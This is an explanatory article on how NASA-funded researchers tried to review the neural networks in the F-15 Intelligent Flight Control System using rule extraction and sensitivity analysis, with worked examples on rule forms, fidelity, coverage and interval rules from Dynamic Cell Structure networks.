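# Rule Extraction and Sensitivity Analysis for Reviewing Trained Neural Networks: NASA's Flight Control Work and After

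## The F-15 flight control networks and the aim of reviewing them like code

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program gives good answers on examples. Rule extraction and sensitivity analysis are two ways to examine a trained network. Rule extraction turns the network into a list of if-then statements. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the network's outputs change when its inputs change slightly. In the early 2000s, the US space agency NASA supported work on both methods for the neural networks in an experimental flight control system that flew on a modified F-15 fighter. The aim was to let engineers review a network roughly as they review ordinary flight software.

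### How engineers review flight software

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that software meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that it serves its intended use (Mackall, Nelson and Schumann, 2002, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*).

At NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California, which ran the F-15 flights, requirements were numbered sentences containing the word "shall". *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the test routine for later software on the same aircraft. Testers wrote a procedure for each "shall" statement, the test conductor and a witness marked the result pass or fail, and every failure went into a discrepancy report.

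Tests only sample what a program does, so reviewers also read the program and trace it against its design. NASA's software engineering handbook describes tracing in both directions. Tracing from the design to the code reveals functions the programmers left out, and tracing back reveals code that corresponds to nothing in the design, which means the program does something nobody asked for.

The F-15 project's documents contain an easy case for tracing and a hard one. Mackall and colleagues print sample requirements for one of the networks, and among them is a limit on inputs: if the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) is below 0.2, the software resets it to 0.2. A programmer writes one conditional statement for that. A reviewer can find the statement, and it has one requirement behind it. The same list caps the network's largest error at 15% and its average error at 5%, and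 no statement in the program does that job. With one layer of hidden neurons, the network computes

$$y = c + \sum_j u_j \tanh\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are inputs such as Mach number and altitude, $y$ is the output, and $c$, $u_j$, $b_j$ and $w_{ji}$ are numbers fixed by training. The code for this formula takes a few lines and traces without trouble, but the same lines would run a network trained for any other purpose. Whether the output is right depends on the weights. And a change in one weight, as Mackall and colleagues note when they discuss training, may alter the network's response over the whole input space. A reviewer who picks out a single $w_{ji}$ therefore cannot say which requirement it serves, or whether it serves any.

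Their report therefore limited code verification to the network's software, excluding its training, and called for better tools to link requirements to networks. Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, wrote that networks do not fit the usual ways of developing and certifying software, and that networks that keep learning after deployment fit them even less. The problem persisted after the project ended. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe it in much larger networks: when an application needs a neural network, engineers typically cannot break its requirements down into the low-level ones they would check code against. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel still found key aspects of machine learning incompatible with aviation's design assurance standards; Schumann had also contributed to the 2002 report.

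### The aircraft and its pre-trained network

The Intelligent Flight Control System was an attempt to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. Conventional flight control software assumes that the control surfaces work as designed. NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) describes the aim as software that learns on board how the aircraft's flying characteristics have changed after a failure or combat damage, and so helps the pilot to land. It also lists verification and validation procedures for neural network software among the project's objectives, so review was part of the project from early on. The test aircraft was a pre-production F-15B with electronic flight controls and two extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing.

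Its experimental controller worked from a mathematical model of the aircraft, and the model consisted of stability and control derivatives. A stability derivative gives the change in a force or turning moment on the aircraft for a small change in its attitude or rate of rotation. A control derivative gives the change for a small movement of a control surface. For example,

$$C_{m_\alpha} = \frac{\partial C_m}{\partial \alpha}$$

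is the change in the pitching moment coefficient $C_m$, which describes the tendency of the nose to rise or drop, per degree of angle of attack $\alpha$, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. Its counterpart $C_{m_{\delta_s}}$ does the same for the stabilator, the moving horizontal tail. The controller used 26 such numbers: three for the force perpendicular to the aircraft's long axis, four for pitching, five for side force, and seven each for rolling and yawing. With wrong derivatives it computes the wrong surface movements. (These are derivatives of the aircraft's aerodynamics, which the networks produce as ordinary outputs. Sensitivity analysis concerns the derivatives of the network itself.)

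A pre-trained network supplied the 26 values. It replaced a large set of aerodynamic tables, took up little memory, and had fixed weights in flight. The sample specification gives each of its sub-networks between three and five inputs and requires it to run about 40 times a second. In 15 flights in 1999, the controller used this network's output to fly the aircraft. Tech Briefs, a NASA-affiliated magazine, describes the network as supplying derivatives to the closed-loop controller, so its output affected how the control surfaces moved.

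The pilots found roll control good and pitch control worse than it should have been. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, by Williams, attributes the pitch problem to the training data. The developers had used aerodynamic data for square engine nozzles, while the aircraft had round ones, and nobody noticed until the 1999 flights were over. Reviewers would not have found the mistake by reading the program, or by testing the network against the 15% error limit if the test data came from the same aerodynamic database as the training data. When the programme resumed in 2001, the team deliberately left the error in to see whether the learning part of the system would correct it.

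### How the learning network worked

The learning part had two components. The first, a parameter identification program, estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's response to its controls over the last ten seconds of flight. It could do this only when the aircraft was manoeuvring enough to produce useful data, and it could not separate the effects of all the control surfaces because several tend to move together. The engineers cut the number of derivatives it estimated from 26 to 13 and left the other 13 at their pre-trained values. Because the program kept only a short window of data, a second component had to store its estimates.

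The Dynamic Cell Structure, or DCS, did that job. Jorgensen (1997), in *Direct Adaptive Aircraft Control Using Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, developed it for the F-15's derivatives at NASA's Ames Research Center, from an algorithm published in 1994. In the F-15 system, the DCS stored corrections. Each was the difference between the estimated derivative and the pre-trained one, stored with the flight condition in which it arose. Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak (2003), in *Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control*, explain that a single network for all 26 corrections trained slowly and let one axis of motion disturb another, while 26 separate networks took too much computing time. They settled on five, one for each force or moment.

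Here, each DCS neuron's position in the input space is a particular combination of Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip and surface positions. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias describe what happens when a new input $v$ arrives during learning.

1. The network finds the neuron whose position $w$ is closest to $v$. This is the best matching unit. It also finds the second closest.
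2. All the inputs that share a best matching unit form that neuron's Voronoi cell. The cells together fill the input space, and the border between two neighbours lies where an input is equally far from both.
3. A Hebbian learning rule updates the connections between neurons. It sets the connection between the closest and second-closest neurons to 1. It multiplies the other connections by a forgetting constant below 1, and deletes any that fall under a threshold. Neurons that often win together thus stay linked as neighbours.
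4. A Kohonen learning rule moves the neurons. The best matching unit shifts towards the input by $\Delta w = \varepsilon_{\text{BMU}}(v - w)$, and its linked neighbours shift by $\Delta w_j = \varepsilon_N(v - w_j)$. The constants $\varepsilon_{\text{BMU}}$ and $\varepsilon_N$ set the size of the steps.
5. The network adds neurons as it goes. It starts with two and, according to Jorgensen's *DCS-Neural-Network Program for Aircraft Control and Testing*, inserts new ones where they will most reduce the accumulated error.

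The network retrieves a correction using the neuron nearest the current flight condition and that neuron's neighbours, so the correction can vary within a cell.

Each learning step can shift the borders between cells slightly, even when it adds no neuron. In an invented example where Mach number is the only input, two linked neurons are at Mach 0.75 and 0.85, so the border between their cells is at 0.80. An input arrives at 0.78, closer to the first neuron. With step sizes of 0.1 for the closer neuron and 0.01 for its neighbour, the first moves to 0.753 and the second to 0.8493, which moves the border to about 0.8012. An input of Mach 0.801, which belonged to the second cell before this step, now belongs to the first.

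"Closest" also depends on units. Altitude runs to tens of thousands of feet and Mach number to less than two, so altitude would dominate the distance without rescaling. Hageman and colleagues rescaled the inputs, typically giving Mach number the most influence and angle of attack the next most. The cells therefore depend on the scaling set in a configuration file as well as on what the network learned.

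The DCS stayed small, growing to 19 neurons and 68 connections in one simulated acceleration and deceleration, and to 22 neurons and 70 connections on a set of recorded flight data. A neuron's position is also easier to interpret than a weight in the pre-trained network, because it is a flight condition that an engineer would recognise. In that respect the DCS was more promising for a human reader than the pre-trained network, although, unlike that network, it kept changing.

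### What the learning network did in flight

The DCS output did not reach the control surfaces in the first-generation tests. Williams writes that in the summer of 2003 the system flew "open loop", meaning that the aircraft recorded the DCS corrections and transmitted them to the ground but did not pass them to the controller. Other accounts from the time are easy to misread as saying that the corrections were used in flight. Darrah and colleagues write that the system had completed successful testing in flight, and the NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews describes a milestone for a revolutionary flight control system, although it does call the parameter identification "passive".

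Hageman and colleagues had planned a later phase in which the corrections would go to the controller. Their closed-loop results come from a piloted simulator. When they changed the simulated aerodynamics, the aircraft's pitch response drifted away from the pilot's command. They then switched the learning on, and after one set of control movements the response followed the command closely again.

Williams's flight data support the system less directly. In two automated manoeuvres, the parameter identification program found nearly the same correction to $C_{m_\alpha}$, 0.0025 and 0.0024, a change of more than half the pre-trained value. In a simulation, the corrections to the pitch derivatives improved the predicted handling from Level 2 to Level 1, the best grade. But Williams took those corrections from averages of the identification program's estimates, so the result is stronger evidence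 about that program than about how well the DCS remembers its findings. Closed-loop flight with the DCS was still planned when Williams wrote. The learning network that did act on the aircraft in 2006 was a different, second-generation design, as Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

The first-generation system also had a safety monitor that did not require anyone to understand the networks. It checked whether the derivative values lay within known limits and shut off the experimental mode if they strayed too far or for too long. The safety of the 2003 flights therefore did not depend on the work of reviewing the DCS, which was preparation for a system with more authority over the aircraft.

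### Who did the work

The Institute for Scientific Research in Fairmont, West Virginia, did the rule extraction work. It appears in NASA's 2002 documents as the Institute for Software Research. Marjorie Darrah, Brian Taylor and Spiro Skias worked there under NASA research grant NAG5-12069. Ames was also to fund a feasibility study for a software tool with Prologic, a Fairmont company. The institute was a partner in the flight project too, alongside Dryden, Ames, Boeing and West Virginia University.

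A verification and validation working group at NASA Dryden and the Automated Software Engineering group at NASA Ames wrote the 2002 report together. It concentrates on the pre-trained network and leaves most of the problem of online learning to research then in progress. It includes sensitivity analysis as one of several mathematical checks on a network's design. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, describes the two centres' later joint work on procedures and tools for certifying learning systems.

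### The argument for reviewing the rules

Darrah and colleagues wanted rules that could "assist" verification and validation, along with other techniques, and at a minimum give some confidence that the network would behave as intended. They also made a stronger proposal, which was to extract rules that mimic the network and compare them with the original requirements. That comparison counts as a review of the network, in the way that reading code counts as a review of a program, only if four premises are true. They do not list these premises.

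1. The rules agree with the network wherever it will operate.
2. A person can read the rules.
3. Reviewers can compare the requirements with the rules.
4. The network under review is the network that flies.

If the extracted rules differ from the network in some part of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes in which the aircraft may fly, a reviewer can approve the rules while the network does something else there. Agreement on average is not enough, because that part may be where the aircraft gets into trouble. Closer agreement may require more rules or longer ones, and eventually the list is no easier to read than the weights it replaced.

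Some requirements are easier to compare with extracted rules than others. An if-then rule can directly express a limit on the range of an input or output. But the sample requirements in the 2002 report also include acceptable flying qualities when the network's inputs contain errors. Flying qualities depend on the aircraft, the controller and the network together, so a rule about the network's output does not show whether that requirement is met.

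A mechanical check can show that the pre-trained network satisfies the last premise. Its weights do not change in flight, and Mackall and colleagues tell reviewers to confirm that they were not altered before or during installation in the aircraft. The DCS keeps learning in flight, so rules extracted from it describe it at only one instant, as Darrah and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest repeating the extraction to follow the network as it adapts. This records how the network changed up to the latest extraction, but it will have learned more by the time the next failure occurs in flight.

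Sensitivity analysis has a narrower aim than rule extraction. It doesn't produce a substitute for the network, so engineers have no rules to read or to prove consistent with the network. Mackall and colleagues describe it as a check on smoothness, in which engineers change the input slightly, measure how much the output changes, and look for jumps that would otherwise stay hidden. A jump shows where the network needs closer review. If the network is still learning, the measurements go out of date as quickly as extracted rules do. A smooth output can also be wrong, as it could be if the network were trained on data for another nozzle, so engineers would still need another way to check the network against its requirements.

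## Kinds of rules and ways of extracting them

Researchers had been extracting rules from neural networks for more than ten years when the West Virginia group began studying the DCS. Much of the earlier work dealt with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and was often applied to medicine or molecular biology. The methods differ in the form of the rules they produce and in how much of the network's internal structure they use.

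### Four forms of rule

A plain if-then rule joins conditions that are either true or false: "if the landing gear is down and the flaps are extended, then the aircraft is set up for landing". Rules like this can express any classification of yes-or-no inputs, but some classifications need a great many rules.

An M-of-N rule instead requires at least M of N conditions to hold, as in "if at least 3 of these 7 warning lights are on, then abort the test". It would take 35 plain rules to say the same thing, one for each choice of three lights. The M-of-N form suits neural networks because a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. If the weights are about equal, the result depends mainly on how many inputs are active.

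In a fuzzy rule, such as "if the speed is high and the angle of attack is small, then the correction is small", each condition holds to a degree. Mach 0.8 might count as high to degree 0.7 and an angle of 2° as small to degree 0.9. A common convention gives the whole condition the lower value, 0.7. Such rules read almost like English, but their exact meaning depends on the curves that turn numbers into degrees of truth, so a reviewer would have to check the curves as well.

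An interval rule sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, as in "if the Mach number is between 0.70 and 0.80 and the altitude is between 15,000 and 20,000 feet, then the correction is between 0.002 and 0.003". Its condition is a box in the input space. The NASA-funded team used this form for the DCS.

### Working from the outside or the inside

In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) sorted the methods partly by how much of the network's internal structure each one uses. The three researchers updated their scheme in a chapter for Dybowski and Gant's *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* (2001).

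Pedagogical methods use only inputs and outputs. They run the network on many inputs, record its answers and fit rules to the pairs. One example is TREPAN, which builds a decision tree (a branching series of tests). As Dancey, Bandar and McLean explain in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks* (2007), TREPAN generates new inputs that resemble the training data, labels them with the network's answers, and extends the tree at the node $n$ with the largest value of

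$$\text{reach}(n)\,\bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr)$$

Here, reach is the number of examples that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those examples on which the tree and the network agree. The tree therefore grows fastest where it disagrees with the network on the most examples. This method works for any kind of network, but engineers learn whether the tree and the network agree only for the inputs they tried.

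Decompositional methods use the network's weights to derive rules for each hidden and output neuron, then combine them into rules for the whole network. This works only if each neuron behaves roughly like a switch. Even then, the number of input combinations that could turn a neuron on may be enormous.

Eclectic methods use both kinds of information. One, DEDEC, analyses the weights to find which inputs matter most, then learns rules from selected cases that the network has labelled.

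### Reading M-of-N rules from the weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, developed a decompositional method for networks built from rules. They translated an imperfect set of rules from biology textbooks and papers into a network with one unit for nearly every condition and conclusion, and trained it on examples to correct the rules. They then turned the trained network back into rules in six steps.

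1. For each neuron, group the incoming links whose weights are close together. Merging stops when no two groups are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Delete groups that don't matter. A calculation finds groups that can never decide whether the neuron turns on. A second check sets each group's input to zero on every training example and deletes the groups that never make a difference.
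4. Retrain the thresholds while holding the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have shifted when each neuron turns on.
5. Write each neuron as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with its threshold.
6. Where possible, rewrite that rule without weights. If this would take more than five rules, leave it as it is.

One of their examples is a neuron with seven incoming links, three with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average of 1.1. If its threshold is 11, two of the heavier links are enough to activate it because they contribute 12.2, while one heavier link and all four lighter ones contribute only 10.5. The lighter links therefore never change the result, and the neuron reduces to a rule that at least 2 of the 3 heavier links must be active.

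Step 6 is harder when two groups remain. Towell and Shavlik give the condition

$$10 < 5.1\,n_1 + 3.5\,n_2$$

where $n_1$ counts the true conditions among B, C, D and E, and $n_2$ those among X, Y and Z. It becomes three rules: two of the first group, or one of the first group and two of the second, or all of X, Y and Z.

They tested the method on two problems in DNA analysis. In one, the network had to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene. This network had 228 input units and about 3,000 links, and there were 106 examples. The other problem was to find the boundaries at which cells cut out superfluous DNA, with 1,000 examples. In both problems, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks on examples held back from training.

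For promoters, the method reduced the network to nine rules. A rival method, which searches for every combination of links that can turn a neuron on, produced 322. The nine rules also showed that the network had learned to ignore a whole group of conditions in the original biological rules. Several of the nine still contained weights, however, and Towell and Shavlik themselves called the set "somewhat murky".

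Their fidelity figures are more troubling for a reviewer. The rules gave the network's answer on 99% of the promoter training examples and 93% of the boundary examples. But where the network was wrong, they matched it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for boundaries. Towell and Shavlik attribute the rules' good accuracy to the extraction process, which prunes weak links that had picked up accidental patterns in the training data. That explanation also fits the low agreement on errors. Such pruning is welcome if the rules will replace the network, but if the network itself will fly and the rules are for review, they leave out many of the mistakes the reviewer is looking for.

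The method also requires that each unit be either nearly fully on or nearly off, and that training not change what the unit represents. The F-15 networks computed continuous derivatives from continuous flight conditions, so treating their units as switches would have discarded most of their computation.

### Proving a rule with validity intervals

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presents validity interval analysis, a method for networks whose individual neurons have no clear meaning. The method tries to prove that a proposed interval rule always holds for the network. It assumes an exception exists, gives every neuron a range of possible values, and narrows the ranges until one is empty or they stop shrinking.

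A small invented network shows how this works. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden neuron $h$ and an output $y$:

$$h=\sigma(4x_1+4x_2-4),\qquad y=\sigma(6h-3),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The network classifies an input as unsafe if $y$ is above 0.5. The proposed rule is "if $x_1\ge 0.7$ and $x_2\ge 0.6$, then unsafe".

An exception would need $y\le 0.5$. Working backwards from the output, we get $6h-3\le 0$, so $h\le 0.5$. Working forwards from the inputs, we find that the smallest weighted sum in the box is $4(0.7)+4(0.6)-4=1.2$, so $h\ge\sigma(1.2)\approx 0.77$. Since $h$ cannot satisfy both bounds, the rule holds for every input in the box.

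If the rule is widened to $x_1\ge 0.5$ and $x_2\ge 0.4$, the smallest weighted sum falls to $-0.4$, and $h$ can be as low as about 0.40. The proof fails because values of $h$ between 0.40 and 0.5 are no longer ruled out. The backward step still narrows down where exceptions can lie. For $h$ to be at most 0.5, $x_1+x_2$ must be at most 1, so any exception has $x_1\le 0.6$ and $x_2\le 0.5$. One exception is the corner of the box at (0.5, 0.4), where the output is about 0.36.

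Larger networks need linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under given limits. The method is also more likely to fail to prove a true rule on a larger network, because it keeps a separate range for each hidden neuron and may combine a low value of one with a low value of another even if no input produces both. It still never proves a false rule. Later tools that prove requirements directly on a network also compute bounds layer by layer.

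To find rules worth testing, Thrun started with a single input, used the network to classify it, and gradually widened the limits as long as the proof succeeded.

Andrews, Tickle and Diederich, in Dybowski and Gant, classify this as a pedagogical method because the rules connect inputs directly to outputs. The label is misleading if it suggests that the method ignores the weights. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre, who ran the method in *Knowledge Extraction from Radial Basis Function Networks and Multi-layer Perceptrons*, describe it as using the weights and thresholds, as the calculation above does.

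Thrun's main test used a robot arm mounted on a table, where some combinations of joint angles would drive the tip of the arm into the tabletop. The network learned the arm's geometry from 8,192 examples. Thrun lists four inputs, five hidden units and four outputs, although the arm had five joints. In one extracted rule, the arm is safe if the second joint angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°. The rule uses only two of the ten possible limits and covers 17.1% of all joint positions. Few of the later rules were as general.

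| Rules extracted | Share of joint positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half the space on average, which doesn't fit these figures.)

The small network above helps explain the slow progress. Its unsafe region is the triangle where $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1. The best single box covers half of that triangle, and the best three cover three quarters. In general, $n$ boxes leave at least $1/(n+1)$ of it uncovered, so 99% coverage takes 99 rules. This network has only two inputs and one straight boundary, while the robot arm had five joints and a curved boundary.

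Gaps remained near the boundary between safe and unsafe because the rules there were small and specific, and this is where a reviewer would most want to know what the network does. According to the chapter in Dybowski and Gant, the method failed to produce a complete set of rules for NETtalk, a harder task in which a network learns to read text aloud. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into short and accurate sets of rules.

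### Judging the extracted rules

Andrews and colleagues classify rule extraction methods by five criteria: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internal structure, whether the network needs special training, the quality of the rules, and the computing effort. Quality has four parts. Accuracy is how often the rules are correct on new examples, and fidelity is how often they match the network. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Consistency has had two meanings. In the 2001 chapter, a method is consistent if repeated runs on one trained network give the same rules. Dancey and colleagues require the rules to stay the same across different training sessions of the network, so their definition also tests the training.

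Thrun's results show why coverage matters, though it is not one of the four. An invented example shows how it differs from the others. Engineers have a network that labels flight conditions safe or unsafe, and three short rules extracted from it. They test both on 1,000 conditions whose correct labels they know. The rules apply to 800 of these. On those 800, the rules are right 790 times, the network is right 750 times, and the two agree 760 times. On the other 200, the network is right 150 times.

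- Coverage is 80%.
- Fidelity is 76% of all conditions, or 95% of those that the rules cover. A report that gives only the 95% hides the gap.
- The network's accuracy is 90%. The rules' accuracy is 79% overall and almost 99% where they apply.
- Readability is excellent, since there are only three rules.

The rules classify better than the network where they apply, but they are a misleading description of it, because in 40 conditions the network is wrong and the rules give the right answer. Towell and Shavlik's results follow this pattern. The percentages also depend on which inputs the engineers try, so a test made up mostly of cruising flight could miss disagreements in other conditions.

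Andrews, Tickle and Diederich recognised that the criteria can conflict, and for safety-critical uses they recommended putting accuracy and fidelity ahead of comprehensibility. This order suits a diagnostic aid, but reviewing a network by its rules requires both fidelity and readability. They also cited proofs by Golea that finding the smallest equivalent set of plain rules for a trained network is NP-hard, as is finding the best M-of-N rule for even a single neuron. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Practical methods therefore take shortcuts, which may miss a rule that matters in only a few situations.

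### Why RULEX and LREX did not fit the DCS

Two existing methods looked close to what the NASA-funded team needed. Both work on networks in which each hidden unit responds only to inputs near its own centre, much as each DCS neuron handles the flight conditions nearest to it. Each hidden unit can therefore be turned into one interval rule without a search.

RULEX, by Andrews and Geva, requires a network whose hidden units consist of pairs of S-shaped curves, one pair for each input. Each pair has a centre, a breadth and a steepness, and RULEX calculates the limits of the rule directly from these three numbers. Training must also keep the units from overlapping, so that each rule can stand alone. McGarry and colleagues adapted the idea to radial basis function networks, whose hidden units respond most strongly at a centre and more weakly further from it, but they had to find a suitable steepness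 value by experiment.

LREX was their own method for radial basis function networks. *Analysis of Rules Discovered by the Data Mining Process* (McGarry, 2002) describes how it makes a rule from each hidden unit. The rule's limits for each input lie a certain distance below and above the unit's centre. That distance depends on the unit's width and on a statistic of the training examples that activate the unit. The weights leading to the output determine the rule's class. For example, a rule for the iris species setosa puts sepal length between 4.17 and 5.83, which is 0.83 on either side of a centre at 5.0.

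The number of rules depends on the number of hidden units. McGarry reports 20 rules with 83% accuracy on a small artificial problem, and 100 rules with 94% accuracy on vibration data from industrial machines. The method works less well when one hidden unit serves several classes, because the rule can specify only one class. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre write in *Knowledge Extraction from Local Function Networks* that networks trained on difficult data tend to share hidden units in this way.

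Darrah and colleagues say only that RULEX and LREX were "too specific to be directly applied" to the DCS. This is probably because both methods calculate a rule's limits from a breadth, steepness or width, and a DCS neuron, as the team describes it, has none of these. The flight control outputs were also continuous, so there was no class for a rule to predict. The team kept the outline of LREX, with one interval rule per unit, but took the limits from the training data in each cell.

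## Interval rules and how well they matched the network

Limits taken from training data are easy to compute. Darrah and colleagues set out the whole procedure in five steps.

1. Train the DCS on a data set.
2. Record the best matching unit of every training input.
3. Group the inputs that have the same best matching unit.
4. Find the smallest and the largest value of each input variable in each group.
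5. Write one rule per group. Its condition joins all the limits with "and". For a classifier, the conclusion is the category that belongs to the neuron. For a network that computes numbers, the conclusion is a lower and an upper limit for each output.

The procedure involves no search, and it never produces more rules than the network has neurons.

### Boxes and cells

The box in a rule describes the training data that fell in a Voronoi cell rather than the cell itself. The sides of the box are parallel to the axes, and each side is set by the most extreme training input in that direction. The cell has flat borders that may slant in any direction, and an outer cell is unbounded because every input has a nearest neuron, however far away it is.

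An invented network with two inputs, both between 0 and 1, shows what can go wrong. It has one neuron at (0, 0) and another at (1, 1), so the border between their cells is the diagonal line $x_1+x_2=1$. On both axes, the training inputs range from 0 to 0.9 in the first cell and from 0.2 to 1 in the second. At (0.8, 0.8) the network uses the second neuron, but the point is within both cells' ranges, so both rules apply. At (0.95, 0.01) the network uses the first neuron, but neither rule applies. The two rules overlap on 49% of the square and leave 4% of it uncovered.

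More training data would close the gap but make the overlap worse. The first cell reaches almost to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so with enough data its box would grow to fill the whole square. The other box would too, and both rules would then apply everywhere. The published procedure has no order of precedence for overlapping rules and no default answer for inputs outside every box.

Darrah and colleagues write that they recorded the best matching units during training, while the neurons were still moving. An input near a border could then be grouped with a neuron that was no longer its nearest. Their step-by-step listing, however, puts the recording after training, which would avoid this.

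### The Iris test

For its first test, the team chose a standard data set of 150 iris flowers from three species so that it could compare its results with other researchers'. The data set gives the length and width of each flower's sepals and petals. The team divided the flowers at random into five groups of 30, trained a DCS on four of the groups, extracted rules, and used both the network and the rules to classify the fifth. It did this five times, testing on a different group each time.

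One printed rule identifies a flower as *virginica* if its sepals are 5.6 to 7.9 cm long and 2.2 to 3.8 cm wide, and its petals are 4.8 to 6.9 cm long and 1.4 to 2.5 cm wide. A botanist could check this rule against a field guide. But the rules matched the network's answer for only 123 of the 150 flowers (82%). Darrah and colleagues do not report how often the network or the rules named the right species, or how many of the 27 disagreements were flowers that no rule covered.

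With 150 flowers, chance alone could have moved the result by several points. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times 0.18}{150}}\approx 0.031$$

and about two standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from 76% to 88%. This calculation is generous, since it treats the 150 comparisons as tests of a single set of rules. There were five networks and five sets of rules, and each set faced only 30 flowers. For any one of them, the margin is about 14 points either way.

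Gaps of the kind in the invented example could account for much of the disagreement. If a cell holds $n$ training inputs and a new input from the same source lands in that cell, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the order of the $n+1$ values. Its chance of being the smallest or the largest, and so outside the rule's limits, is $2/(n+1)$ for each variable. With $d$ variables that vary independently, the chance of falling inside the box is

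$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^{d}$$

For 40 flowers in a cell and four measurements, this comes to 82%. The match with the reported figure is partly luck, because a flower's measurements are related to each other and many flowers have identical values, which both make gaps rarer. Still, boxes built from a few dozen examples will miss a good share of new cases. With 1,000 examples in the cell, the chance rises to 99%, and overlaps then matter more than gaps.

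Iris is also an easy test for rules of this form. McGarry and colleagues tried LREX, the method that the NASA-funded team adapted, on 14 data sets. On Iris, its interval rules classified 93% of the flowers correctly and the network 96%. The gap was smaller on only one data set, a logic problem with four examples. On sonar echoes with 60 inputs, the rules were right 57% of the time and the network 95%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 38% of the echoes. On one set of spoken vowels, 200 rules were right 9% of the time and the network 62%. LREX sets its interval limits differently, so these figures don't apply directly to the DCS, but they are a reason not to expect the Iris result to hold on harder data.

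### The flight rules

The harder data set, from an F-15 simulator at West Virginia University, had seven input variables and 26 outputs, which the team divided among the five DCS networks. The network for pitching moments used four of the inputs and produced four derivatives. Darrah and colleagues print three of the rules extracted from it.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.73926 to 0.7738 | 0.77404 to 0.78946 | 0.78455 to 0.8178 |
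| Altitude (feet) | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 | 19,206 to 19,999 |
| Angle of attack (degrees) | 2.1508 to 2.4619 | 1.8323 to 2.1414 | 1.2545 to 1.8311 |
| Sideslip (degrees) | −0.079 to 0.004 | −0.022 to 0.021 | −0.208 to 0.649 |
| Pitching moment from angle of attack | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 | 0.274 to 0.405 |
| Pitching moment from canards | −0.0026 to 0.0030 | 0.0032 to 0.0080 | 0.0080 to 0.0167 |
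| Pitching moment from stabilator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pitching moment from pitch rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first box ends at Mach 0.7738 and the second begins at 0.77404. At Mach 0.7739 none of the three rules applies, although the network still finds a nearest neuron and produces an output.

That gap is only 0.00024 wide, and an engineer might dismiss it, but there are much larger gaps at the corners. For example, no rule in the table covers Mach 0.75 at 20,000 feet, an ordinary flight condition, even though both numbers fall within the table's ranges. The rule that includes Mach 0.75 starts at 20,271 feet, and the rules that include altitudes around 20,000 feet start at Mach 0.774 or higher. The three boxes together fill about 8.5% of the smallest box containing them all, and almost all of that 8.5% comes from cell 3. Rules for other cells may cover some of the remainder.

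The likely reason is the path of the simulated aircraft. From cell 1 to cell 3, Mach number rises while altitude and angle of attack fall, as they would in an accelerating descent. The training inputs lie along a line through the input space, and the boxes lie end to end along that line. The network's cells extend from the line on all sides, into conditions that were not in the training data and that the rules do not cover.

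The boxes for cells 2 and 3 nearly overlap. Their ranges of Mach number, altitude and sideslip overlap, and their ranges of angle of attack are only 0.0012 degrees apart. One more training input could have made the boxes overlap.

The rules' conclusions are harder to use than their conditions. In cell 1, the canard limits run from slightly below zero to slightly above it, so the rule doesn't even determine the sign of the value. The stabilator and pitch-rate values are zero in all three rules, which Darrah and colleagues don't explain. If the data held corrections to the pre-trained derivatives, as they did in the flight system, the zeros may belong to derivatives that the identification program did not estimate.

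The team did not report fidelity for any of this. They write that the rules' accuracy is harder to judge on flight data than on the iris data, and that they would first look at how much of the input space the rules cover, then at the distance between the boxes and the true cell borders. Both checks concern the rules' conditions and would not compare the rules' outputs with the network's.

A classifier and a rule agree when they give the same species. The flight networks produce a number where the rule gives an interval, so agreement has to be defined. Checking whether the number lies inside the interval is a weak test, because a rule that allowed every possible value would always pass. In cell 3, the upper limit for the angle-of-attack derivative is 48% above the lower one. The sample requirements for the pre-trained network capped its largest error at 15%, so an error three times that size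 could go unnoticed inside this rule.

Engineers could instead take the midpoint of each interval as the rule's answer and count how often it falls within a chosen tolerance of the network's output. The fidelity figure would then depend on the tolerance and on whether all four outputs must match at once. If engineers averaged agreement over the outputs, the two zero outputs would guarantee a score of at least 50%, as long as the network also returns zero for them.

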